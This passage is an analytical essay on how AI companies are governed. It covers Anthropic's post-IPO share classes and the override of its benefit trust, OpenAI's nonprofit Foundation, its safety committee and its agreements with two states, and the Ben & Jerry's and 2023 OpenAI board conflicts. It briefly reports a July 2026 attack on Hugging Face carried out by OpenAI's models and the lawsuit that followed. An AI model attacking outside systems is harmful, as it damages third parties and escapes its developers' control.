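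### Five classes of stock

Anthropic reorganized its stock when it went public. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale closed the next day, with investors buying 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. The company now has five classes of common stock, three of which exist only for voting.

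| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

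The members of Founder LLC are seven of Anthropic's co-founders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark and Tom Brown. Its single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on any matter put to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before.

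The number of votes attached to the Class F share adjusts to keep it at 50.1% of the total. If Class A holders have 7 billion votes, the Class F share has about 7.03 billion. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would gain about a billion votes too. A funding round therefore can't end the founders' control, although it ended the veto of the hypothetical founders who held 30% of their company.

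Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides. Any four of the seven can therefore direct the share's votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* observes. Dario Amodei needs the support of three other founders to do so. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that some decisions need a higher threshold. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the proportions in which Class A holders voted, subject to a quorum.

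The arrangement can end, though possibly not for a long time. If fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition period begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing, as International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes. The founders' special votes would thus last about 18 months after the number of eligible founders first fell below three. Before that, control could become very concentrated, because two people could direct 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters if four founders left and three stayed.

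Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms (The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives the details). In any one year, stockholders could then replace only about a third of the directors they elect, which would slow a hostile investor. The staggered terms need not slow the trust if it can still remove its own directors before their terms end.

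Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the trust might lose its Class T stock. If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained it, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. This protection is weak because Delaware law gives directors so much latitude in balancing public benefit against profit. A new holder could elect directors who balanced the two very differently without breaking the law.

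The trust's right to elect most of the board was meant to make the board more independent of management, but it also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. A controlled company does not have to maintain an independent nominating and corporate governance committee. Anthropic used this exemption to give Daniela Amodei, one of its executives, a seat on that committee.

The trust and the founders can block each other in some decisions. For example, if loyal directors fill the trust's four seats, the trust can stop a merger at the board, and Founder LLC can stop one at the stockholder vote. Outside investors who wanted a merger would have to persuade both, so it is harder for them to escape the trust by merging Anthropic into another company than it would be if the founders had only their Class A shares.

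### Who can overrule the trust now

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On this reading, that power survived the share sale, but different people now hold it. Critics of the 2023 design had mostly worried about outside investors, especially Amazon and Google, which they thought might own enough of the company to form a supermajority with a few others.

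Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, still own large stakes in Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) puts Amazon's at close to 11% and Alphabet's at nearly 10%, counting all potential shares. But Amazon's 1.92 billion shares and Alphabet's 1.79 billion are non-voting, so neither company can currently use them to vote to abolish the trust. The shares generally convert to Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, which could give that buyer votes.

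The founders' position is much stronger. After the offering, each owned about 3.2% of the Class A stock, which carried 1.6% of total votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together, the seven have about 22.4% of the Class A votes. On general matters, they also have the Class F share's 50.1%, which brings their total to 61.3% (50.1% plus seven times 1.6%).

The number of allies the founders need for an override depends on the threshold and on whether the Class F share counts towards it. The table gives this number for two illustrative thresholds, 75% and 85%, assuming that everyone votes in a single pool and that all seven founders vote the same way.

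| Votes that count | Founders' share | Share of other votes they need at 75% | Share of other votes they need at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A only | 22.4% | 68% | 81% |
| Class A and Class F | 61.3% | 35% | 61% |

If the Class F share counts, nobody can override the trust without the founders. Even if it doesn't, the founders can almost always prevent an override. At a 75% threshold, their opponents would need the votes of nearly 97% of all other Class A shares, and at 85% even all of those shares would not be enough. The founders are therefore well placed to protect the trust from investors, but they are also the group best placed to lead an effort to override it.

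In that case, the employees could be the trust's last defense, particularly if an override needs a majority of their Class E shares in a separate vote. Many presumably joined Anthropic because of its mission, which gives them a reason to defend the trust, and a vote among a large staff is hard to arrange quietly. But the founders are their bosses, and a profitable release could raise the value of any stock they own. Their consent is therefore less independent of the founders than one might expect from the number of voters. A secret ballot would help, as would a rule giving the trustees time to make their case to the staff before the vote.

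The employees would lose this role when the founders lose theirs, because the Class E and Class F shares lapse together. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

### Whether the trust has real power

Stein-Perlman's original complaint was that Anthropic took credit for the trust without publishing enough for outsiders to judge it. The trust's power to elect most of the board would mean little if investors could easily abolish the trust, and he didn't know how large a majority they needed to do so. The certificate reassured him slightly, because he found nothing alarming in it, but he still had all his concerns in some form.

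Some of his concerns have since been answered. The trust did gain the right to elect a majority of the board, and the two investors who worried people most can't vote. His complaint about secrecy held up better, since two years later loops was still guessing at the contents of the trust agreement. His concern about vacancies also held up. A trust that leaves its own seats empty gives people reason to doubt that it would act quickly in a crisis.

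One reason for an override is the trustees' power. Five people whom stockholders did not elect can choose most of the directors of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and they choose their own successors. If they proved incompetent or fell under someone's influence, the company might have no way to remove them without an override. Morley and colleagues describe the override as a failsafe that protects stockholders from the trustees' actions, and they stress that the whole design is an experiment.

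This is a good reason to have some remedy against bad trustees, but an override works just as well against good trustees who have blocked a lucrative release. Anthropic could have separated the two cases better, for example by letting a supermajority dismiss the trustees only if an independent body, such as a panel of retired judges, then chose the replacements. Stockholders could still have removed incompetent trustees but would have had much less to gain from removing competent ones.

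The founders' special votes raise a different problem. In the filing, Anthropic described the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and this claim has some support. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they left OpenAI in 2020, have stayed together since, and have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. They probably care more about safety than the average buyer of Class A shares does. Most people who worry about AI risk would likely prefer control by the founders to control by public investors.

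But the founders also run the company, and the trust was meant to be a check on whoever runs it. Suppose the trustees concluded that Dario Amodei was taking unacceptable risks and had their directors dismiss him. Amodei and six close colleagues would largely determine whether an override followed. Each owned a stake worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, including about $4 billion not pledged to charity. The main reason for having trustees is that they have no such stake.

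Dividing power among seven people is better than giving it to one. Anthropic's chief executive must persuade at least three of the others, whereas SpaceX concentrated power in Elon Musk when it went public. But two of the seven are siblings, and some have known each other for more than a decade. Their judgments are bound to be correlated, so requiring four votes protects the trust much less than four independent vetoes would.

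The trust could still replace its directors, and they could replace the chief executive, before anyone organizes an override. At a listed company, an override would probably also attract a lot of publicity, and the founders would have to explain why they were removing a safeguard they had created, which might well deter them. But trustees who expect to lose a fight with the founders may never start one, and outsiders would not be able to tell whether the trustees were holding back or were satisfied with the company's conduct.

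The trust's choice of directors is not very reassuring on this point. Mowshowitz thinks the directors look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have run large organizations or served in government, which should help them question management, but none of them is known for work on AI risk. The rule against financial interests also covers only the trustees, not the directors they choose. Hastings, for example, has 9,410 Anthropic shares through stock awards, worth about $780,000 at the offering price. That is a trivial sum for a billionaire, but it might matter more to another director.

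Investors did not seem to mind the arrangement. Anthropic had warned them that the trust and the founders might have different interests from theirs, and that the structure could make it harder to remove directors or complete a merger the company did not want (summarized in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*). They still paid $83 a share, above the earlier range of $70 to $78. This is evidence that a company can raise enormous sums with such a trust in place, but weaker evidence that the trust has power, because investors would also have paid that price if they expected it never to block anything important.

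The trust will be strongest after most of the founders have gone, which could be decades away. The decisions it was designed for may come much sooner, given how much AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. If the most dangerous models arrive in the next few years, the founders will probably still hold their special votes, and trustees who try to restrain the company against the founders' wishes will risk being overruled.

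## OpenAI's nonprofit control and its agreements with two states

A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can override its trust, but OpenAI's stockholders have no such power over the charity that oversees their company's mission. OpenAI's founders set up the charity in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. Now called the OpenAI Foundation, it controls OpenAI Group PBC, a newer public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. Only the Foundation's directors can give up that control, and two state attorneys general can take them to court if they do so improperly.

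### Why a charity's purpose is hard to change

A charity has directors but no owners. It may run a business, but it cannot distribute the profits to private people, and if it sells the business, the proceeds must still serve the charity's purpose. Directors can sometimes reword that purpose, but the law generally ties the assets a charity already has to the purpose for which it acquired them. The directors of a cancer charity therefore can't spend its endowment on an opera house. At an ordinary company, the board and a majority of stockholders could make an equally drastic change.

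States rely on their attorneys general to enforce a charity's obligations because its beneficiaries, unlike those of an ordinary trust, are usually too numerous and too vaguely defined to sue. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as the representative of OpenAI's beneficiaries, "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business there. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so it answers to both offices.

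An attorney general is much like the third party in Schelling's house sale, whom the seller could pay to release the buyer from his bet. A company can't lawfully pay an attorney general, but it can offer things a state wants. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records the state's agreement with OpenAI, opens by citing thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year for California's economy. When California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the deal in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won. Voters elect the attorneys general of both states, so a successor may care more or less about AI safety. The public generally can't force either attorney general to bring a case.

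### From capped profits to a public benefit corporation

In 2019 OpenAI created a commercial subsidiary to raise money from investors. It capped what they could earn, and all profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the subsidiary's management. OpenAI reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from the technology that Microsoft, a major investor, had the right to use. In principle, the nonprofit could have built AGI and declined to sell it.

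OpenAI's start as a nonprofit limited what it could do later. The law professor Jesse Fried, who wrote about the Ben & Jerry's case with Idan Reiter, discusses this in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). In his view, the original nonprofit form was the only part of its structure that OpenAI chose. Once it needed funds, it took the best arrangement that form allowed.

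In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The table compares this plan with what came before and after it, based on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
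|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Over management | None beyond a minority stockholder's | Appoints directors, can veto safety and security decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Profits above the caps | Go to the nonprofit | No caps | No caps |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
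| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | Only through the powers above |

Jennings had opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan came out, and Bonta was also investigating. After both offices pressed OpenAI, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general then negotiated the details for months. Jennings hired outside lawyers and, as financial adviser, Moelis & Company, the investment bank whose founder's vetoes were at issue in the Delaware litigation. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed its recapitalization, which reorganized who owns its shares and what rights those shares carry.

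OpenAI's case is good evidence that charitable status makes oversight commitments harder to change. Its leaders wanted to end nonprofit control and had investors' support, but after more than a year they had to settle for less. No safety framework has limited its own company's efforts to change it in the same way. However, OpenAI still got much of what it wanted.

The nonprofit's main loss was the profit cap. Suppose the caps had limited all investors together to $1 trillion. If OpenAI had returned only $500 billion, a 2% stake would have given the nonprofit about $10 billion, while its new 26% stake would give it $130 billion. But if OpenAI had returned $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $9 trillion under the caps, while a 26% stake would give it $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added. The nonprofit gave up part of its claim on profits above the caps in exchange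 for a larger share of profits below them. That may be a sensible trade for a foundation that makes grants, but it is a poor one for a charity founded on the idea that AGI might make its owners richer than anyone in history.

The warrant entitles the nonprofit to an undisclosed number of additional shares if the PBC's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this condition gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when the public would benefit from caution. The nonprofit's existing shares have a similar effect, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no such stake. By September 2026 the nonprofit's shares were worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 5% would cost the nonprofit about $10 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases.

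### What the two states obtained

California put its conditions in a memorandum that OpenAI signed, and Delaware put a very similar list in a Statement of No Objection. Some of the conditions are promises that OpenAI can't drop without a state's agreement. Others only require OpenAI to tell the states before it makes a change.

| Condition | Who can change the arrangement | What the states can insist on |
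|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the PBC's directors | The Foundation's board, by giving up its special shares or agreeing to an amendment | 21 days' notice |
| PBC directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The PBC's board and stockholders, with the Foundation's written approval | That the rule stays in the certificate |
| A Foundation committee can halt releases | The Foundation's board | That the power continues, with advance notice of material changes |
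| At least two directors serve only on the Foundation's board | The Foundation's board chooses them | That the seats exist |
| OpenAI gives notice of major governance changes | No one at OpenAI alone | Complete information before the 21 days begin |

The Foundation's control depends on a special class of stock, Class N (unrelated to Anthropic's class of the same name). As long as the Foundation holds this stock, it alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell material assets, or create most new kinds of shares that vote on directors. The approval requirement closes some common gaps because it also covers changes that single out the Foundation's rights "by way of merger or otherwise", and because it applies to sales of material assets, not just of substantially all assets. It might not cover a license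 to use the model weights.

Stockholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. As long as the Foundation holds 26% of the shares and votes them against a removal, its opponents need about 90% of all the other shares. If new share issues reduced its stake to 15%, they would need about 78%. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements, so stockholders can put pressure on a director they consider too committed to the mission, but they can't elect a less committed one.

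### The duty to consider only the mission

OpenAI's certificate is much stricter than the lenient balancing duty of an ordinary PBC. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". A director who voted to release a dangerous model because a rival was about to take OpenAI's customers would break this rule. Proving the violation would be hard, because directors seldom record such a motive, and the director could argue that losing customers to a careless rival would also harm the mission.

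The rule doesn't apply to decisions outside safety and security, such as lobbying against AI regulation, but the boundary is unclear. Not For Private Gain found that by September 2026 OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", and that the contract and board resolution defining the committee's powers were not public. A narrow interpretation could leave the rule with little effect, even if the certificate were never amended.

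The mission has also become less specific. Fortune (2026) traced how OpenAI's filings described it over the years, and the current version no longer includes the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, told the magazine that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety unless the mission mentions it explicitly. Fried thinks the deletion matters little because the attorneys general still require a focus on safety. Delaware's announcement partly supports him, since it describes the mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. But the wording would matter much more if a later attorney general agreed to relax the specific conditions, because the general mission would then be most of what remained.

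OpenAI also agreed that the PBC would publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, and use it to carry out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise doesn't legally bind the PBC because it isn't in the company's certificate. Still, publishing the Charter makes it harder for OpenAI to abandon the promise quietly.

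### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee was much weaker at first. In May 2024, OpenAI announced that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board within 90 days (OpenAI, 2024). Its four members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it was reviewing. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI safety, joined after OpenAI appointed him to its board, and he later became chair. In September 2024, the board gave the committee authority to oversee how OpenAI develops and releases its models.

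The 2025 agreements protect that authority in several ways. The committee belongs to the Foundation, so the PBC's board can't dissolve it. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The PBC must sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair can't sit on the PBC's board, but may attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

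The Foundation's board could still weaken the committee through its choice of members. The memorandum limits only the chair to one board. It would have been better to apply that limit to most of the committee, since a majority of members who also run the business could outvote the chair.

If the committee failed, for commercial reasons, to stop a dangerous release, the attorneys general could sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting their duties. The Foundation could also sue the PBC for ignoring the committee, but most of the people who would decide whether to sue also sit on the PBC's board.

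### Notice, and who can waive it

OpenAI must give at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control of the PBC, a change to its mission, or a material reduction in the rights of the Class N stock. California also gets notice before either headquarters leaves the state. A notice that omits material facts doesn't start the 21 days. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The 21-day notice period is about four times as long as the one in Anthropic's older certificate.

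An attorney general who objects after receiving notice has no veto, however, and must persuade a judge that the Foundation's directors would be breaching their duties. Twenty-one days is not long to prepare such a case against a company with OpenAI's resources. But the threat of a lawsuit during a share sale or merger may be enough to make the company negotiate, as it was in 2025.

Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement ends only if both California and OpenAI consent in writing, but they would not need a judge's approval or a public hearing. An attorney general could also fail to enforce a condition, which would attract even less attention. Delaware's separate conditions provide some protection, because OpenAI would have to persuade both offices to be free of the terms they share. But the two offices worked closely together in 2025, so their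 judgments may not be fully independent.

### The first year

In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and had delayed others by asking for more data before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is better evidence of the committee's power than any clause in the memorandum. But OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee requested the delays. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that caused the company little trouble.

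The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was a harder test for the committee. OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation that followed, but by September the public still did not know whether it had heard about the earlier warning signs.

The Foundation seems to have little capacity to supervise the PBC on its own. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone for this work, although it had hired several people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description is surprising because the nonprofit's committee is supposed to overrule the PBC on safety.

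The memorandum requires the PBC to provide staff, technology and other resources free of charge to the extent that the Foundation reasonably requires them, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the deal after one year, reads this more strictly, as requiring the Foundation to staff the committee properly. Under the actual wording, the Foundation could demand a team of researchers and access to unreleased models, and the PBC would have to supply them. If the Foundation has not asked, OpenAI has probably not broken the agreement, but the committee's part-time members must still review the work of thousands of employees, relying largely on what those employees tell them.

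Nine of the 11 Foundation directors who would make such a demand also sit on the PBC's board. Two of the nine, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined in July 2026, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The overlap makes it easier for the Foundation to learn what the PBC is doing, but it also requires directors to judge their own decisions. The agreements require annual training on the duties these directors owe to each board. Training is a weak remedy for a conflict of interest, particularly when the PBC's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

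OpenAI must also have a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board, but that board decides who counts as independent. *OpenAI Report Card* draws on evidence from the Musk trial to question some directors' outside interests. About two months after the agreements, for example, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras. Altman held shares in Cerebras, as did Adam D'Angelo, another director and an original member of the safety committee.

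On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as the second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He joined the safety committee and attends PBC board meetings as a non-voting observer.

Critics noted that the appointment was the minimum the agreement required and that it came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices. Both points are fair, but Christiano was a better choice than the agreement required. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to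 an acceptable level. Still, nine of the Foundation's directors can outvote him and Kolter. He asked people to judge OpenAI by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

The PBC must publish a report at least once a year to show its progress toward the mission, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. It had not appeared by early September, when the group Not For Private Gain said it should cover how OpenAI defines safety and security decisions, when the committee had used its powers, what staff and money the committee had, and whether its rights would survive a share sale. The memorandum requires none of these details. A promotional account of medical research and grants to charities might satisfy it, so the report will be useful to outsiders mainly if the attorneys general press for more in their regular meetings with OpenAI.

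### Musk's lawsuit and California's

Musk helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. He argued that OpenAI had betrayed its mission to the public by becoming a for-profit business (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*). A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026.

Founders and donors have difficulty enforcing a charity's mission. They normally have to show that the charity broke a legal duty to them in particular, and they have to sue before the filing deadline. But OpenAI's central promise was to humanity, and the law leaves enforcing such promises mainly to attorneys general. The verdict does not bind either state, since neither was a party to the case, and California's memorandum preserves the attorney general's rights in other litigation.

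There are good reasons to limit when founders and donors can take a charity to court. Musk would have benefited commercially if a court had severely weakened OpenAI, however sincere his beliefs about its mission, and a private plaintiff can drop a case in exchange for a settlement that doesn't help the public. But these limits mean that if both attorneys general are too busy or timid to act, or are satisfied with OpenAI's conduct, there may be nobody else to enforce the founding promise.

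Musk's case still helped the public, because it forced witnesses to testify under oath. Without it, the committee's requests for delays and Taylor's description of the Foundation might never have come out. Before the trial ended, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations asked Bonta to reconsider the agreement in light of the new evidence (EyesOnOpenAI's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026)). He had left himself some room to do so, since California promised not to object to the recapitalization on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts. Reversing the transaction would be much harder than adding conditions, however, because investors have since bought shares relying on it.

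In November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack and the company's safety practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could also have used against a developer with no charitable parent and no agreement with the state. He is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender the profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

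California is suing both the PBC and the Foundation, which was meant to protect the mission and restrain the PBC. If the state wins, a judge could impose safeguards directly, which would matter more than most of what the Foundation has visibly done so far.

The case also raises doubts about whether the memorandum secures the information it was supposed to. It requires senior PBC staff to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and OpenAI to give the office timely information about the company's operations. Yet the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta served an investigative subpoena in September and that his office complained OpenAI had still not answered detailed questions about other incidents. OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively. The right to meet regularly evidently does not replace access like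 METR's at Anthropic.

### Whether OpenAI will ask for easier terms

OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), but had not listed by October. Fried told Gioino in June that if the structure makes it difficult to sell shares at a reasonable valuation, it would not surprise him for OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement.

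OpenAI's history makes this plausible, since the company has already tried once to end nonprofit control and emerged from the negotiations with its profit caps removed. Fried also thinks investors have reason to worry. He sees little that would constrain the Foundation's directors more than the nonprofit directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 were constrained, and he regards Anthropic's stockholder override as a useful check that OpenAI lacks. He doesn't expect the current directors to do anything drastic, but investors have to consider who might replace them over the next few decades.

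Anthropic's share sale, five months after Fried spoke, makes his condition less likely to hold, because neither the trust nor the founders' special votes deterred investors. OpenAI would struggle to argue that nobody will buy shares in a company with a mission guardian. It could still argue that its own guardian is worse for investors because stockholders can never remove it, a difference the market has not yet tested.

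As with Anthropic's trust, investors may not expect the Foundation to use its powers, at least while nine of its 11 directors also run the PBC. They would have more reason to demand changes if the Foundation hired its own staff, appointed more directors like Christiano, and began to hold back profitable models for months at a time. OpenAI's management might then ask the states for easier terms because the agreements had started to work.

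The lawsuit makes this a bad time for OpenAI to ask Bonta for concessions. But lawsuits often end in settlements, and a settlement could reopen the memorandum. OpenAI might offer stricter testing rules and outside audits in exchange for weaker control by the Foundation. Whether the public benefited would depend on whether the new rules were easier to enforce than the powers they replaced.

OpenAI may not need permission to make the largest change. The memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock, which carries the power to appoint the PBC's directors. The committee's right to halt releases comes from a separate contract and would not automatically end, but the Foundation could no longer replace PBC directors who resisted a halt. The board would have to give the states 21 days' notice, and the states would then have to accept the change, negotiate over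 it or go to court.

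## What happens when formal powers meet pressure from investors, staff and governments

The OpenAI Foundation's predecessor had even more control over the business than the Foundation has now, but when its directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they had to take him back within five days. A certificate of incorporation establishes who has the power to decide, but it can't guarantee that engineers will stay, investors will keep funding the company or a government will remain friendly.

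### Ben & Jerry's independent board

The Ben & Jerry's board that Unilever accepted in 2000 had 11 seats. Nine belonged to independent directors, who appointed their own members and could be removed only by a majority of the independent directors. As Fried and Reiter explain, the board could stop the chief executive from using or licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably thought would damage the brand's essential integrity. But Unilever appointed the chief executive, who managed everyone else, and Unilever kept every power that the agreement did not expressly give to the board.

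The board had some influence while its conflicts with Unilever stayed private. In 2008, by the board's own account, it objected to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever kept the factory open.

In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. The Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, went on selling there, apparently because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse sales based on location. A year later the company announced that it would let his license lapse at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a sentence to the announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. The directors were the official custodians of the brand but did not control its website, so they sent their own statement to NBC.

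Unilever then came under pressure itself. More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Gioino puts the total at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of Unilever's market value of about $150 billion. The political attention probably hurt more than the sales. Fried and Reiter note that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in value very quickly, but the company had also just released disappointing results, so it is unclear how much of the loss the ice cream dispute caused.

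In June 2022, Unilever used its control of the assets to get out of the dispute. It settled Zinger's lawsuit and gave him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories, including the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent directors sued, and in the settlement Unilever promised to buy from Palestinian almond farmers and to pay human rights groups $2.5 million a year for two years. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups, but Unilever could reasonably withhold consent. It refused her first two choices, and an arbitrator upheld the refusal. The directors sued again in November 2024, alleging among other things that Unilever had blocked statements about Gaza.

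In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, because the foundation's trustees were resisting an audit. Unilever also spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum left the independent directors' right to choose one another in place, but changed the bylaws to limit directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026 the board consisted of two company appointees.

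Less than a year earlier, van den Hoek (2025) had found in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* that the board's formal control was "surprisingly resilient" and much more effective than the contractual promises around it. That was a fair conclusion from the first 25 years, but the right to choose successors gives a board little control if the owner can decide who is eligible.

A federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed most of the directors' case on 21 August 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), he held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue missed payments. The agreement gave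 the board duties and a method of succession, but apparently no clear right to defend either in court.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation. *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reported that co-founder Ben Cohen considers the appointments improper, while the company says they follow the merger agreement. Cohen and co-founder Jerry Greenfield have since explored a sale to the company's employees. Magnum would have to agree, but it said the brand is not for sale, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*.

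The brand still speaks out on politics. Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026) describes a campaign in Washington under the slogan "Fudge Fascism" and a post criticizing the Trump administration over mail-in voting. So the social mission has so far outlasted the independence of the people who were supposed to guard it, but the present board has not shown that it could keep to a position the owner found expensive.

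### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit directors had far more formal power than Ben & Jerry's board. They controlled the subsidiary that employed the staff, chose their own successors and owed investors no duty to make a profit. The subsidiary had warned investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. Microsoft, which held 49% of the subsidiary, learned of this only minutes beforehand.

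Microsoft could not outvote the directors, but OpenAI ran on its servers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, reports that Altman had once told an interviewer OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut it off. Microsoft did not cut OpenAI off, but offered to hire Altman, their colleagues, and Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors behind Altman's dismissal, and Mira Murati, whom the board had named interim chief executive.

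The employees had a lot of money at stake. They had rarely been able to sell their shares. After the dismissal, outside investors began pulling out of plans to buy those shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. When a sale went ahead in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, about 2.8 times the $29 billion of the year before.

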